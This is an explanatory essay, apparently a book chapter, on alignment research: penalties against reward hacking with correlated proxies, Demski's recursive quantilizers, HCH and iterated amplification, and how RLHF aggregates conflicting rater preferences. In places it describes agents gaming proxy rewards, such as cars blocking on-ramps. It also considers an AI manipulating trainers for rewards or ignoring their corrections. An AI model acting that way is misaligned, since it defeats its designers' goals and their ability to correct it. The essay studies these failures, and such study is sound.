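Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

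For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.8, a quantilizer that picks from the top half gains 0.8 on the proxy and has a chi-squared divergence of 1, so it is guaranteed to gain at least 0.25 in true reward. With q = 1%, the proxy gain rises to 2.7 but the divergence rises to 99, and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Knowing the correlation gives us more information than Taylor assumed, so we can guarantee an actual improvement, but only for mild optimisation.

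For sequences of decisions, they compare how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, much as Kosoy does. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true rewards in their five tests, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

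| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
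| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the policy it started from. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, keeping the motorway flowing freely. The new penalty beat the KL penalty in every task, though only slightly for the chatbot, where each answer counts as a single decision.

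These results show each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that nobody could do this in real use. They instead train the agent against the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy, and choose r by the worst-case result. Their agents beat those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to choose r when the true correlation is unknown.

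### Mild optimisation in current training

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among the ways to limit optimisation, but recent experiments have mostly concerned related methods, and some developers have been removing such limits. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the KL penalty because such models need to move far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with a check on whether the final answer is correct. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), several similar projects also dropped the penalty, and one found that it stalled progress on competition mathematics, while two others kept it and still did well. There is less need to limit how hard a model pursues correct answers in mathematics, because they can be checked, but this argument doesn't extend to tasks where the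 score is a prediction of what people will like.

For those tasks, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards flatter regions of the proxy instead. It argues that hacks often lie at sharp peaks, where small changes to the model alter the score a great deal. This method worked better than the KL penalty in its tests, but it relies on hacks being sharp, and a flat region could still be a bad one.

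*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a KL penalty still helps in long training runs if developers periodically reset it to measure distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Each reset makes the latest model the new standard of ordinary behaviour. Even if no stage could more than double an action's probability, ten stages could multiply it by 1,024. Trusting the original model is therefore not enough reason to trust the tenth, and someone has to judge whether each new standard is still safe.

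## Recursive quantilizers: learning how to judge as well as what to do

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, wanted an AI to learn how to make that judgement as well. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he proposed using quantilizers to choose the value functions and base distributions for later quantilizers, so that people could correct every standard in the system. He started from the example of language, where people learn correct usage although nobody is the final authority on it.

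### What language learners manage

A child learns English from examples that contain mistakes, such as "teh" for "the", yet she learns to spot the mistakes. None of her sources defines correct usage. Grammar books contain rules that usually hold, linguists are still working out the others, and fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Demski calls this kind of correct behaviour "normativity", which is roughly what people mean by "should".

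Imitation isn't enough to learn norms, since a system that copies human text will copy the typos. Demski also distinguishes learning norms from value learning, because norms come from complex negotiations between people and need not maximise anything. A learner can also follow norms better than the people it learned from. If a model trained on human writing had perfect spelling and consistently clear arguments, people would recognise its writing as better than human.

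One commenter suspected that the rules are incomplete only because languages change, and that the Académie française could probably write a good set of rules for French if it stopped changing. Demski replied that even if English usage stopped changing today, nobody could state all its rules, and people would still make mistakes about the ones they could state.

Language shows that learners can succeed with unreliable teachers, but it doesn't show that there is no ground truth. If every English speaker came to accept "teh", it would be a word, so one could treat speakers' settled usage as the ground truth. Moral questions are harder because people disagree about them far more than about spelling, and few would accept that universal approval could make slavery right.

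Demski gives a more philosophical argument in *Normativity* (2020). What someone should do depends on her goals, her beliefs, and how to turn the two into a decision. She can be unsure about each of these, and about how to handle that uncertainty. Facts about her brain or behaviour might settle what her values are, but Demski thinks there is no ground truth about what she ought to value. She has only a process for revising her views, including her view of what makes a revision legitimate.

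A commenter objected that any such process needs some fixed rules, so part of it can never be revised. Demski accepted this, but compared the fixed part to a computer's hardware, which places few limits on the programs it can run. He also said people could stop teaching the AI once its remaining doubts about how to reason were close enough to their own.

### What feedback would have to cover

*Learning Normativity* lists criteria for a system that learns in this way. Several follow from the fact that any piece of feedback may be wrong. Suppose a teacher is fairly sure that an answer is bad. She could tell the system to set the probability that the answer is bad to 90%, whatever it believed before. Or she could report only the strength of her evidence, for example by telling the system to multiply the odds by nine. A system that started at 50% moves to 90% either way. But if it had good reason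 to start at 10%, the second method moves it only to 50%. Demski prefers the second method because the teacher doesn't have to work out the right final probability.

The system should also be able to learn how to interpret feedback, and to reinterpret earlier feedback in light of what it learns. For example, it might learn that when people call something "weird", they often mean that it is unusual but sometimes mean that it is bad. It might also learn that a trainer's judgements are less reliable just before lunch.

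Designers also cannot write a perfect loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. If the AI learns human values instead, designers still have to supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. If the AI learns those assumptions too, the same problem returns one level up. Demski thinks each step up gains something, because people can give rough guidance at every level. He therefore wants the AI to learn at all levels at once. With infinitely many levels, this is possible only if lessons carry over from one level to another. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly all of them.

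The remaining criteria concern how the system reaches its answers. Suppose an AI forms the hypothesis that whatever people reward is good. This hypothesis predicts rewards very well, so praise and blame for the AI's answers can't count against it, even though it implies that manipulating people into giving rewards is good. People can reject it only if they can comment on the AI's reasoning, which Demski calls process-level feedback. Their comments must apply to every part of the system, because a module that handled the comments but was exempt from them could have the same fault.

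Deleting a bad hypothesis isn't enough either. Suppose a system gives five hypotheses a probability of 20% each, and three of them share a flaw. If a trainer deletes one of the three, the remaining four rise to 25% each so that the total is still one, and these include the other two flawed hypotheses. The system needs to learn what was wrong with the deleted hypothesis so that it can lower the probabilities of the others with the same flaw.

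### The first model

Demski offered recursive quantilizers as a proof of concept, since he feared that his criteria might simply look impossible. In this model, the quantilizer chooses among objects that each have four parts. For an editing assistant, one object might contain:

- an output, such as a corrected paragraph
- a value function, which scores other objects
- a base distribution over other objects
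- a setting for q

At each step, the system draws three objects at random. It takes the value function from one, the base distribution from another and q from the third, then quantilizes to pick a new object. The new objects supply the parts for the next round. The process stops when it reaches a stationary distribution, a mix of objects that another round would leave unchanged. The user takes the output of an object drawn from this mix. Applying the standards in this mix produces the same mix of standards, so another level of judges above them would make no difference.

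A stationary distribution can be bad. For example, a mix in which every object gives high scores to cruel objects and proposes only cruel objects is also stable. Human feedback therefore has to steer the system towards one stable mix rather than another. In Demski's design, it does this by changing the odds of each starting mix. If people mark down an object, the system lowers the probability of the starting mixes that tend to lead to it. This takes an enormous amount of computation, because testing one starting mix means running the whole process many times.

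Testing the ingredients of a mix separately wouldn't be enough. Suppose each object is labelled 0 or 1, and a step draws two objects and outputs 1 if their labels differ and 0 otherwise. The output is always 0 if the starting objects are all 0s or all 1s, but it is 1 half the time if they are half of each.

The model accepts feedback on a corrected paragraph, on how to score paragraphs, on what counts as ordinary behaviour, and on how to judge a method of scoring. But Demski found two serious faults in it. First, someone has to write the rule that turns a comment such as "weird" into a change in probabilities, and that rule stays fixed however much the system learns about what people mean. Second, the starting objects could be malicious. They might select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so that feedback on the final objects would no longer reach them. People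 could mark down particular starting objects directly, but because no earlier object selected those, the system would learn nothing general about what sort of judge lets them through.

### The second model

In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), published a few weeks later, Demski replaced the four-part objects with question-answering systems. A user can ask one of these systems for help with a paragraph, for a base distribution over question-answering systems, or for a value function to judge them by. People supply the initial base distribution and value function, and training then alternates between a slow process and a fast imitation of it:

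1. Quantilize the human-supplied base distribution, using the human-supplied value function. Call the resulting distribution of systems A₁.
2. Train a model, D₁, to produce similar systems quickly. This is called distillation.
3. Draw two systems independently from D₁. Ask one for a value function and the other for a base distribution, then quantilize to get A₂.
4. Distil A₂ into D₂, and go back to step 3 with D₂ in place of D₁.

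If distillation were perfect, the process would converge on the same result as an ideal version with unlimited computing power. Demski pictures the ideal version as a very large tree, where two systems from separate branches supply the standards for selecting the next system. No system evaluates itself, and a system's judge may notice mistakes that the system would miss. But all the branches start from the same human-supplied material, so they can share any mistakes in it.

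The human-supplied value function can draw on a large set of examples. Some would be people's answers to ordinary questions. Others would show people inspecting a system's code, or the steps it took to reach an answer, and marking what looks wrong. Systems would then learn to inspect one another in the same way. Demski left open how to choose q, but designers could keep it fixed or have a third system supply it.

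### HCH and iterated amplification

Demski's second model resembles earlier proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, including HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had such a machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had many problems.

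The definition may allow too many answers. If Hugh always repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer satisfies the definition. Limiting the number of consultations prevents this, because the last copy of Hugh has to answer without the machine.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described iterated amplification, a way to train a model towards something like HCH. Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design. A human expert breaks this into smaller questions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The expert can use the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for the version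 in which the model simply learns to copy the assisted human.

Christiano and colleagues say that the objective is implicit in how the expert combines the smaller answers, with no external score to define a good answer. Combining them usually requires value judgements as well as facts. They contrast this with IRL, which has to identify preferences that nobody observes.

They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up the problems, whereas the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human expert, and every question had a correct answer. The results show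 that training can be stable when the model never sees those answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

Unlike HCH, Demski's scheme lets people criticise the way people reason, and the system can then adopt a better method. In HCH, a human makes every decision about how to use the machine's answers. This may make HCH safer, but it also limits the system to problems that people know how to break down. If we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to fix it. Demski argues that if people would consider HCH the ideal way to reason, recursive quantilization should end up approximating HCH.

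Demski also hopes to use knowledge that people can't easily check. For example, GPT-3 might have had some representation of what a writer was really thinking, but nobody knew how to train it to report this reliably. People have to be able to understand every step of the reasoning inside HCH, so it couldn't use such alien concepts. A recursive quantilizer could, if some chain of approved reasoning eventually approved of using them. If no such chain exists, Demski argues, then no robustly aligned method could use them either. This standard is persuasive for the ideal version, but a system that had gone wrong in an early round might reject good reasoning later, so its refusal wouldn't show that no acceptable chain existed.

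### Literal at first, interpreted later

People want an AI to work out what they mean, but they also want it to keep listening to their feedback. These goals conflict because a system that is free to reinterpret feedback can explain away any criticism. Demski proposes taking feedback literally only in the first round.

Suppose a trainer writes "weird" beside two of an editing assistant's suggestions. The human-supplied value function might count both comments as criticism, which is the literal reading. Systems selected in the first round could then judge that one suggestion was bad and the other only unusual, and their more careful reading would shape the second round. However, a system that ignored criticism would do badly in the first round. People can also mark down judges that accept such systems, and judges that accept those judges. In the ideal version, the final result depends entirely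 on the literal reading and also reflects the best reading that later systems can find.

This works only if all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people will want to look at half-trained systems and comment on what they see, and those systems will interpret the comments in their own way. After several rounds, a system may be certain that the trainer is mistaken about something important, and ignore her feedback.

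Demski therefore recommends adding a lot of human feedback before running many rounds. With too little feedback, repeated rounds might produce nonsense, or a capable system with bad aims. Early in training, he would often restart from scratch when new feedback arrived, so that the first, literal round would account for it. He doesn't know how to tell when a system has gone too far to accept correction, and says the problem needs an engineering solution.

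### How errors build up

Quantilizing once multiplies the risk of catastrophe by at most 1/q, but recursive quantilizers do this repeatedly. Suppose each round's output becomes the next round's base distribution. If the first base distribution produces a catastrophic system with probability c, the risk after n rounds is at most c/qⁿ. With c at one in a million and q at 10%, this bound is one in 100,000 after one round, one in 1,000 after three, and 1 after six, at which point it guarantees nothing. If every round ranks systems the same way, six rounds are equivalent to quantilizing once with q set to one in a million.

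The true risk could be much lower than this limit. Later judges should be better at recognising catastrophes, so they could select against dangers that earlier rounds could avoid only by optimising less. Demski hoped that each round's risk might fall fast enough to keep the total negligible, but he had no proof.

Ordinary mistakes can accumulate too. Each new system depends on a value function from one system and a base distribution from another, and Demski points out that if either is bad enough, the result will be bad. In a toy model, every system is either good or bad, and one bad input makes the output bad. If 1% of systems are bad at first, the share after one round is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and it roughly doubles in each of the next few rounds. If each system instead depends on three others and is bad only when at least two of them are, a share p of bad systems becomes 3p² − 2p³ after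 one round.

| Round | One bad input spoils the output, 1% bad at first | Two of three must be bad, 10% bad at first | Two of three must be bad, 60% bad at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.23% | 72% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0.002% | 80% |
| 7 | 72% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

If it takes two bad inputs out of three to produce a bad system, the process corrects itself as long as fewer than half the systems are bad at first. This range of starting points is called a basin of attraction. If one bad input is enough, there is no such basin, and even a tiny share of bad systems grows. Demski needs a process that behaves like the majority rule, which requires base distributions that always include some good proposals and value functions good enough to correct the errors that random selection introduces.

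The majority rule also assumes that the three inputs go wrong independently, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same trainers.

Demski also worries that good values may not have the only basin of attraction. Many other value systems are probably just as consistent and just as stable from round to round. If disastrous systems are at least as common as good ones in the base distribution, a q small enough to find a good one no longer limits the risk, as with the rare plan for curing a disease. Excluding the disastrous systems would then depend mostly on the base distribution.

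If people have no true utility function, the scheme has no independent standard for which basin is right, so it can only settle in the one that people's feedback leads to. Trainers in a segregated town and trainers in a civil rights movement might give different feedback and reach different equilibria, each good by its own standards. The two groups would end up agreeing only if they shared enough ideas about how to reason to correct their views on race.

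Demski also doubted whether quantilizers were the right starting point. Each round rebuilds its view of good reasoning from the principles of the previous round, and nothing guarantees that these successive views are consistent with each other. Like the person trading chocolate, the system might accept a series of bets that leaves it worse off. A quantilizer also selects one system at a time, which makes it hard to combine several experts who each understand part of the world.

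### Demski's repairs

In comments on his own post, Demski suggested two changes. The first is to sample small modifications of the current system instead of drawing new systems from scratch. It would then be enough for disastrous changes to be rare among small modifications, even if good systems are rare among all possible systems.

This requires a way to measure how small a change is. A modified system might give nearly the same answers as before but choose a successor with the opposite values. Designers could also compare the answers of the two systems' successors, and of the successors' successors, but each added comparison makes suitable modifications harder to sample.

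Demski also suggests that every round should improve on the last, perhaps in several respects at once, and that the process should stop if it can't find an improvement. For example, each round might have to carry half the risk of catastrophe of the one before. If the first round's risk were 0.1%, the total would stay below 0.2% however many rounds followed. But earlier systems would have to estimate these risks, and Demski notes that a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

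### Does anyone need learning at every level?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the essay on ambitious value learning, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, because when they think about how to judge a way of judging, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought Demski's criteria were too strict, since a method of interpreting feedback might be imperfect but good enough, especially if the AI had learned a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful.

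Demski replied that his system has to be able to accept feedback at every level, but doesn't require it. Shah then asked what the point would be if people never gave any above, say, level five. Demski answered that feedback at one level is also evidence about other levels. Suppose a trainer corrects the way a system judges value functions. The system needs some general skill to do well on that example, and it will use the same skill elsewhere. The correction is also an example of how to judge a judge, so it provides evidence about the next level up. If people fail at level six only because they can't hold that many levels in mind, the system should try to work out what they would say with better memories.

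Shah mentioned Boltzmann rationality as a simple model of feedback that works well because it leaves room for error. Demski agreed that it works for current systems but expected it to fail in much more capable ones. The model goes wrong wherever people's most frequent action isn't their best one, as in the treats game. Shah accepted this and said that developers should update the model as their systems improve. He added that a simple training method can produce a system with a more sophisticated understanding than is built into the method. For example, a language model fine-tuned on human comparisons under the Boltzmann assumption might learn to interpret instructions sensibly at every level.

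They also disagreed about early feedback. Shah argued that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback could lock in a bad way of reading everything that follows, and that if order doesn't matter, it is hard to see how the system could improve its reading over time. Demski proposed restarting training whenever feedback arrives. Every run then begins with a literal reading of all the feedback so far and moves on to better readings, so the order in which feedback arrived makes no difference. Shah still suspected that the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and the two didn't resolve the point. Restarting does solve the problem of order, but every run still begins with the same human-supplied way of scoring feedback, and if that is bad enough, restarting won't help.

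These points reflected a disagreement about how far a method has to scale. Shah rejected the need for one method that works for arbitrarily capable AI. He preferred to build systems whose failures people can notice and fix before continuing. For example, an AI could act only in situations on an approved list and use a safe default elsewhere. Developers could lengthen the list over time. If the method failed to scale, the AI would only be less useful.

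Demski objected that even a system only slightly more capable than any human could do great harm if its values were somewhat wrong, for instance by quietly influencing alignment research. Developers might also underestimate such a system. GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of writer, so he thought it was more capable than any one imitation suggested. Shah answered that developers can inspect a system's reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help them understand later ones. He thought a flaw that survived all this would probably have little effect on what the system did.

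Demski conceded that strong arguments about AI of every capability are hard to make as well. He also acknowledged that his scheme might need a starting system so competent that building it would already require solving the alignment problem. If Shah is right that developers can align AI step by step, they might build the starting system by other means, and recursive quantilization would be one tool among several. If Shah is wrong, it is unclear where the starting system would come from.

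### Reading feedback as a message

John Wentworth had worked on the same problem a few years earlier and reached a different solution, which he described in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). A communication prior is the assumption that someone chose her words in order to be understood.

Suppose Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue circle, and Bob has to guess which. She may say only "red", "blue" or "circle". "Circle" literally fits two of the objects, but if she had the blue circle, she would have said "blue", which fits only that object. "Circle" therefore means the red circle. Bob can then infer that "red" means the triangle, since Alice would have said "circle" if she had the red circle. Each round of reasoning uses the results of the one before, and after a few rounds the conclusions stop changing.

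An AI could apply the same reasoning to its training data, or even to its own source code. If a programmer made a small error, the AI might infer what she meant to write and do that instead. The programmer's model of how people communicate would only have to be close enough for the AI to correct it, so there is again a basin of attraction. Unlike an assistance game, the approach doesn't assume that what people want takes the form of a utility function.

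As with other conventions, more than one code can work, as long as speaker and listener both use the same one. Which code the AI settles on therefore depends on its starting assumptions about how people choose words. People also don't reason through many rounds as Alice and Bob do, so the AI needs a realistic model of human communication. Wentworth says that his idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, and he considers how to point an AI at human values in the first place the biggest obstacle. If everything is open to reinterpretation, an AI that starts outside the basin also has no fixed assumptions to fall back on.

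Demski thought Wentworth had begun to solve the problem of reinterpreting feedback, on which Demski's own first model had made little progress. But he didn't want to build in one model of communication that the system might never outgrow. He would rather design a system that can learn at every level and then teach it how people communicate. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that an AI could move beyond the model it started with.

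### From norms to trust

Demski later returned to feedback on the whole process using logical induction, which models reasoning as a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on statements and gain influence when their bets succeed. A trainer could add any trader to this market, which would let her oppose any hypothesis in it, including the one that whatever she will reward is good. Demski regards this as necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because the trainer still has to recognise the bad hypotheses. The AI would also need to know which feedback is legitimate. It shouldn't trust approval that it got by manipulating her, but if it can reject feedback as illegitimate, it may reject a correction it needs. Demski left open whether a system can avoid both dangers.

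Joel Saarinen surveyed several approaches in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, judged recursive quantilizers the most promising, and planned a small experiment to compare the approaches. Demski moved on to a more general question. He asks in *Seeking Collaborators* when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties, and treats this as part of the question of when one intelligence can trust another. The same question arises in recursive quantilizers whenever standards pass from one round to the next.

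*Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports progress on this work. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. In a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is closer to a real machine's situation. Demski has also taken up condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, hoping to define ideas such as agency and alignment so that the definitions still hold when an AI changes how it describes the world. This would help with feedback that uses categories the AI later abandons.

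According to the profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Demski's current model uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent an AI's. He uses it to study when one should trust the other. The profile also lists a second line of work, in which he guesses what practical advice such a theory would give and looks for experiments on current kinds of AI. The model compares the AI's progress with human progress rather than with a fixed set of human values. But people have often disagreed about which changes in their values were progress, so whoever applies the model will have to decide whose reasoning the human inductor represents.

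## Human feedback when raters share no standard

Companies that train chatbots also have to decide whose judgement counts, and they often do it without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each answer a single score even if the raters disagree, so training it combines their conflicting judgements into one number.

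### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell her boss that she is resigning. RLHF usually has three stages:

1. The chatbot writes several replies. Each rater sees two of them and picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to give each reply a number that predicts the raters' choices.
3. They train the chatbot to write replies with high scores, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

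The second stage normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, where r is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If raters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are three to one, and the formula puts A's score ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. If they also prefer B to C by three to one, C's score is another 1.10 below B's. The gaps add up, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C by nine to one.

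But if only 60% of them do, no three scores fit all the data, so training can only find the closest fit. When each pair is compared equally often, that fit has a gap of 0.49 between A and B and the same gap between B and C.

| Pair | Raters' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 62% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

The fit gives the wrong win rate for every pair but matches each answer's average win rate. In both columns, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 32.5%.

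The formula also can't distinguish two kinds of 75–25 split. A hundred people might all mildly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or 75 people might always choose A and the other 25 always choose B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common ground truth. The approach has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

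### What the scores measure when raters disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions she received. They prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. As the table above shows, the theorem holds because the best fit reproduces each answer's average, and an answer with a higher average gets a higher score.

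Suppose five raters judge three replies to the woman who is resigning. Three rank the blunt reply first, the tactful one second and a rambling one last. The other two rank them tactful, rambling, blunt.

| Reply | Against blunt | Against tactful | Against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

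The tactful reply gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that are widely acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves, at the risk of blandness. Someone might well choose such a rule on purpose. In RLHF it comes with the formula, and the winner can depend on things that have nothing to do with the raters' views of the blunt and tactful replies:

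- If the chatbot had never written the rambling reply, the blunt one would have won by 60% to 40%.
- If it had written three more paraphrases of the tactful reply, and raters were evenly split between the versions, each version would have a Borda count of 58% and the blunt reply would win.
- If developers first reduce each pair to a majority vote, as many do, the blunt reply wins because it beats both of the others.

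Developers can reduce the effect of paraphrases by giving less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but someone then has to decide how to measure similarity.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who like the blunt reply pretend to prefer the rambling one to the tactful one, the tactful reply's Borda count falls to 40% and the blunt reply wins.

The comparisons also don't measure how much the raters care. Pettigrew's two groups of voters had the same rankings but different average utilities, and the same can be true of two groups of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

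In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who rate it come from richer families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that, on a shared utility scale, 80% of the students lose 1 from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it is worth 9.2 on average, but raters reject it by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving full weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate. They also show that RLHF ranks answers by average utility if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

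### Scores with a spread

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, an answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An answer that some raters love and others hate gets a large σ. More data won't make σ disappear, because σ measures disagreement among raters rather than a lack of evidence.

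Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply for half the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

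| Reward model | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the same model, a version that gives each reply a probability for each of several score levels. Learning the spread of scores didn't help by itself. The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its range, so that a reply had to do tolerably well by both standards. The same kind of caution made Rob the robot avoid lava, and in both cases the designers had to choose it.

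The spreads also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the version with means and standard deviations, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning. In the Pell Grant example, a drop would show that students disagree about the grant without showing how badly some of them need it.

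### How far average utility can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility can be lost because this information is missing. They point out that RLHF fits the utility function of a "mythical" representative user, and ask how well a chatbot trained for that user serves the real ones. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility achieved.

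They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of picking a reply is the logistic function of β times its utility advantage over the other. With β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Each user therefore has a true utility function on the same scale as everyone else's, and the only problem is to learn enough about it.

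Even then, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses the special reply. The second group only weakly prefers the others, so it still chooses the special reply 38% of the time. Overall, the special reply wins about half its comparisons (0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%), and so does every other reply. Its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08, but if each user makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish it from the others. With many replies to choose from, any method will probably miss it and achieve only about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

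| Method | Distortion if the chatbot can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning (explained below) | about β/2 | about β/2 |

These figures are for large β. At β = 5, the best possible guarantee is 2.5, and RLHF's distortion is at most 6.4 if the chatbot can change freely.

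The exponential loss arises when raters mostly compare replies that the chatbot can't give. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values reply a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Against c, both a and b win only about two comparisons in 10,000, and b wins slightly more because a few users strongly prefer it. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the chatbot can give c. But if the original model almost never wrote c, the KL limit prevents the chatbot from switching to it. Training then favours b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's.

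This case is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the original model. They also note that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, fits the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes, so its top model may not be the most useful on average.

A single comparison from each rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater under fairly mild conditions. Developers could then maximise average utility or a more egalitarian objective, though they would still have to choose between them. An egalitarian objective is one under which an answer worth 2 to everyone is better than one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest.

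### When even unanimity isn't enough

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give every answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Suppose a model can only reward or penalise length, and every rater ranks answers of 200, 100, 300 and 400 words in that order, from best to worst. Five of the six possible comparisons favour the shorter answer, so the model learns to penalise length. It then scores the 100-word answer above the 200-word one, although every rater prefers the latter.

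*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when its features could represent each rater perfectly. The model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so it may reverse one that everyone agrees on if that improves the fit to others. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on counting majority victories, that respects both unanimous and majority preferences in this setting.

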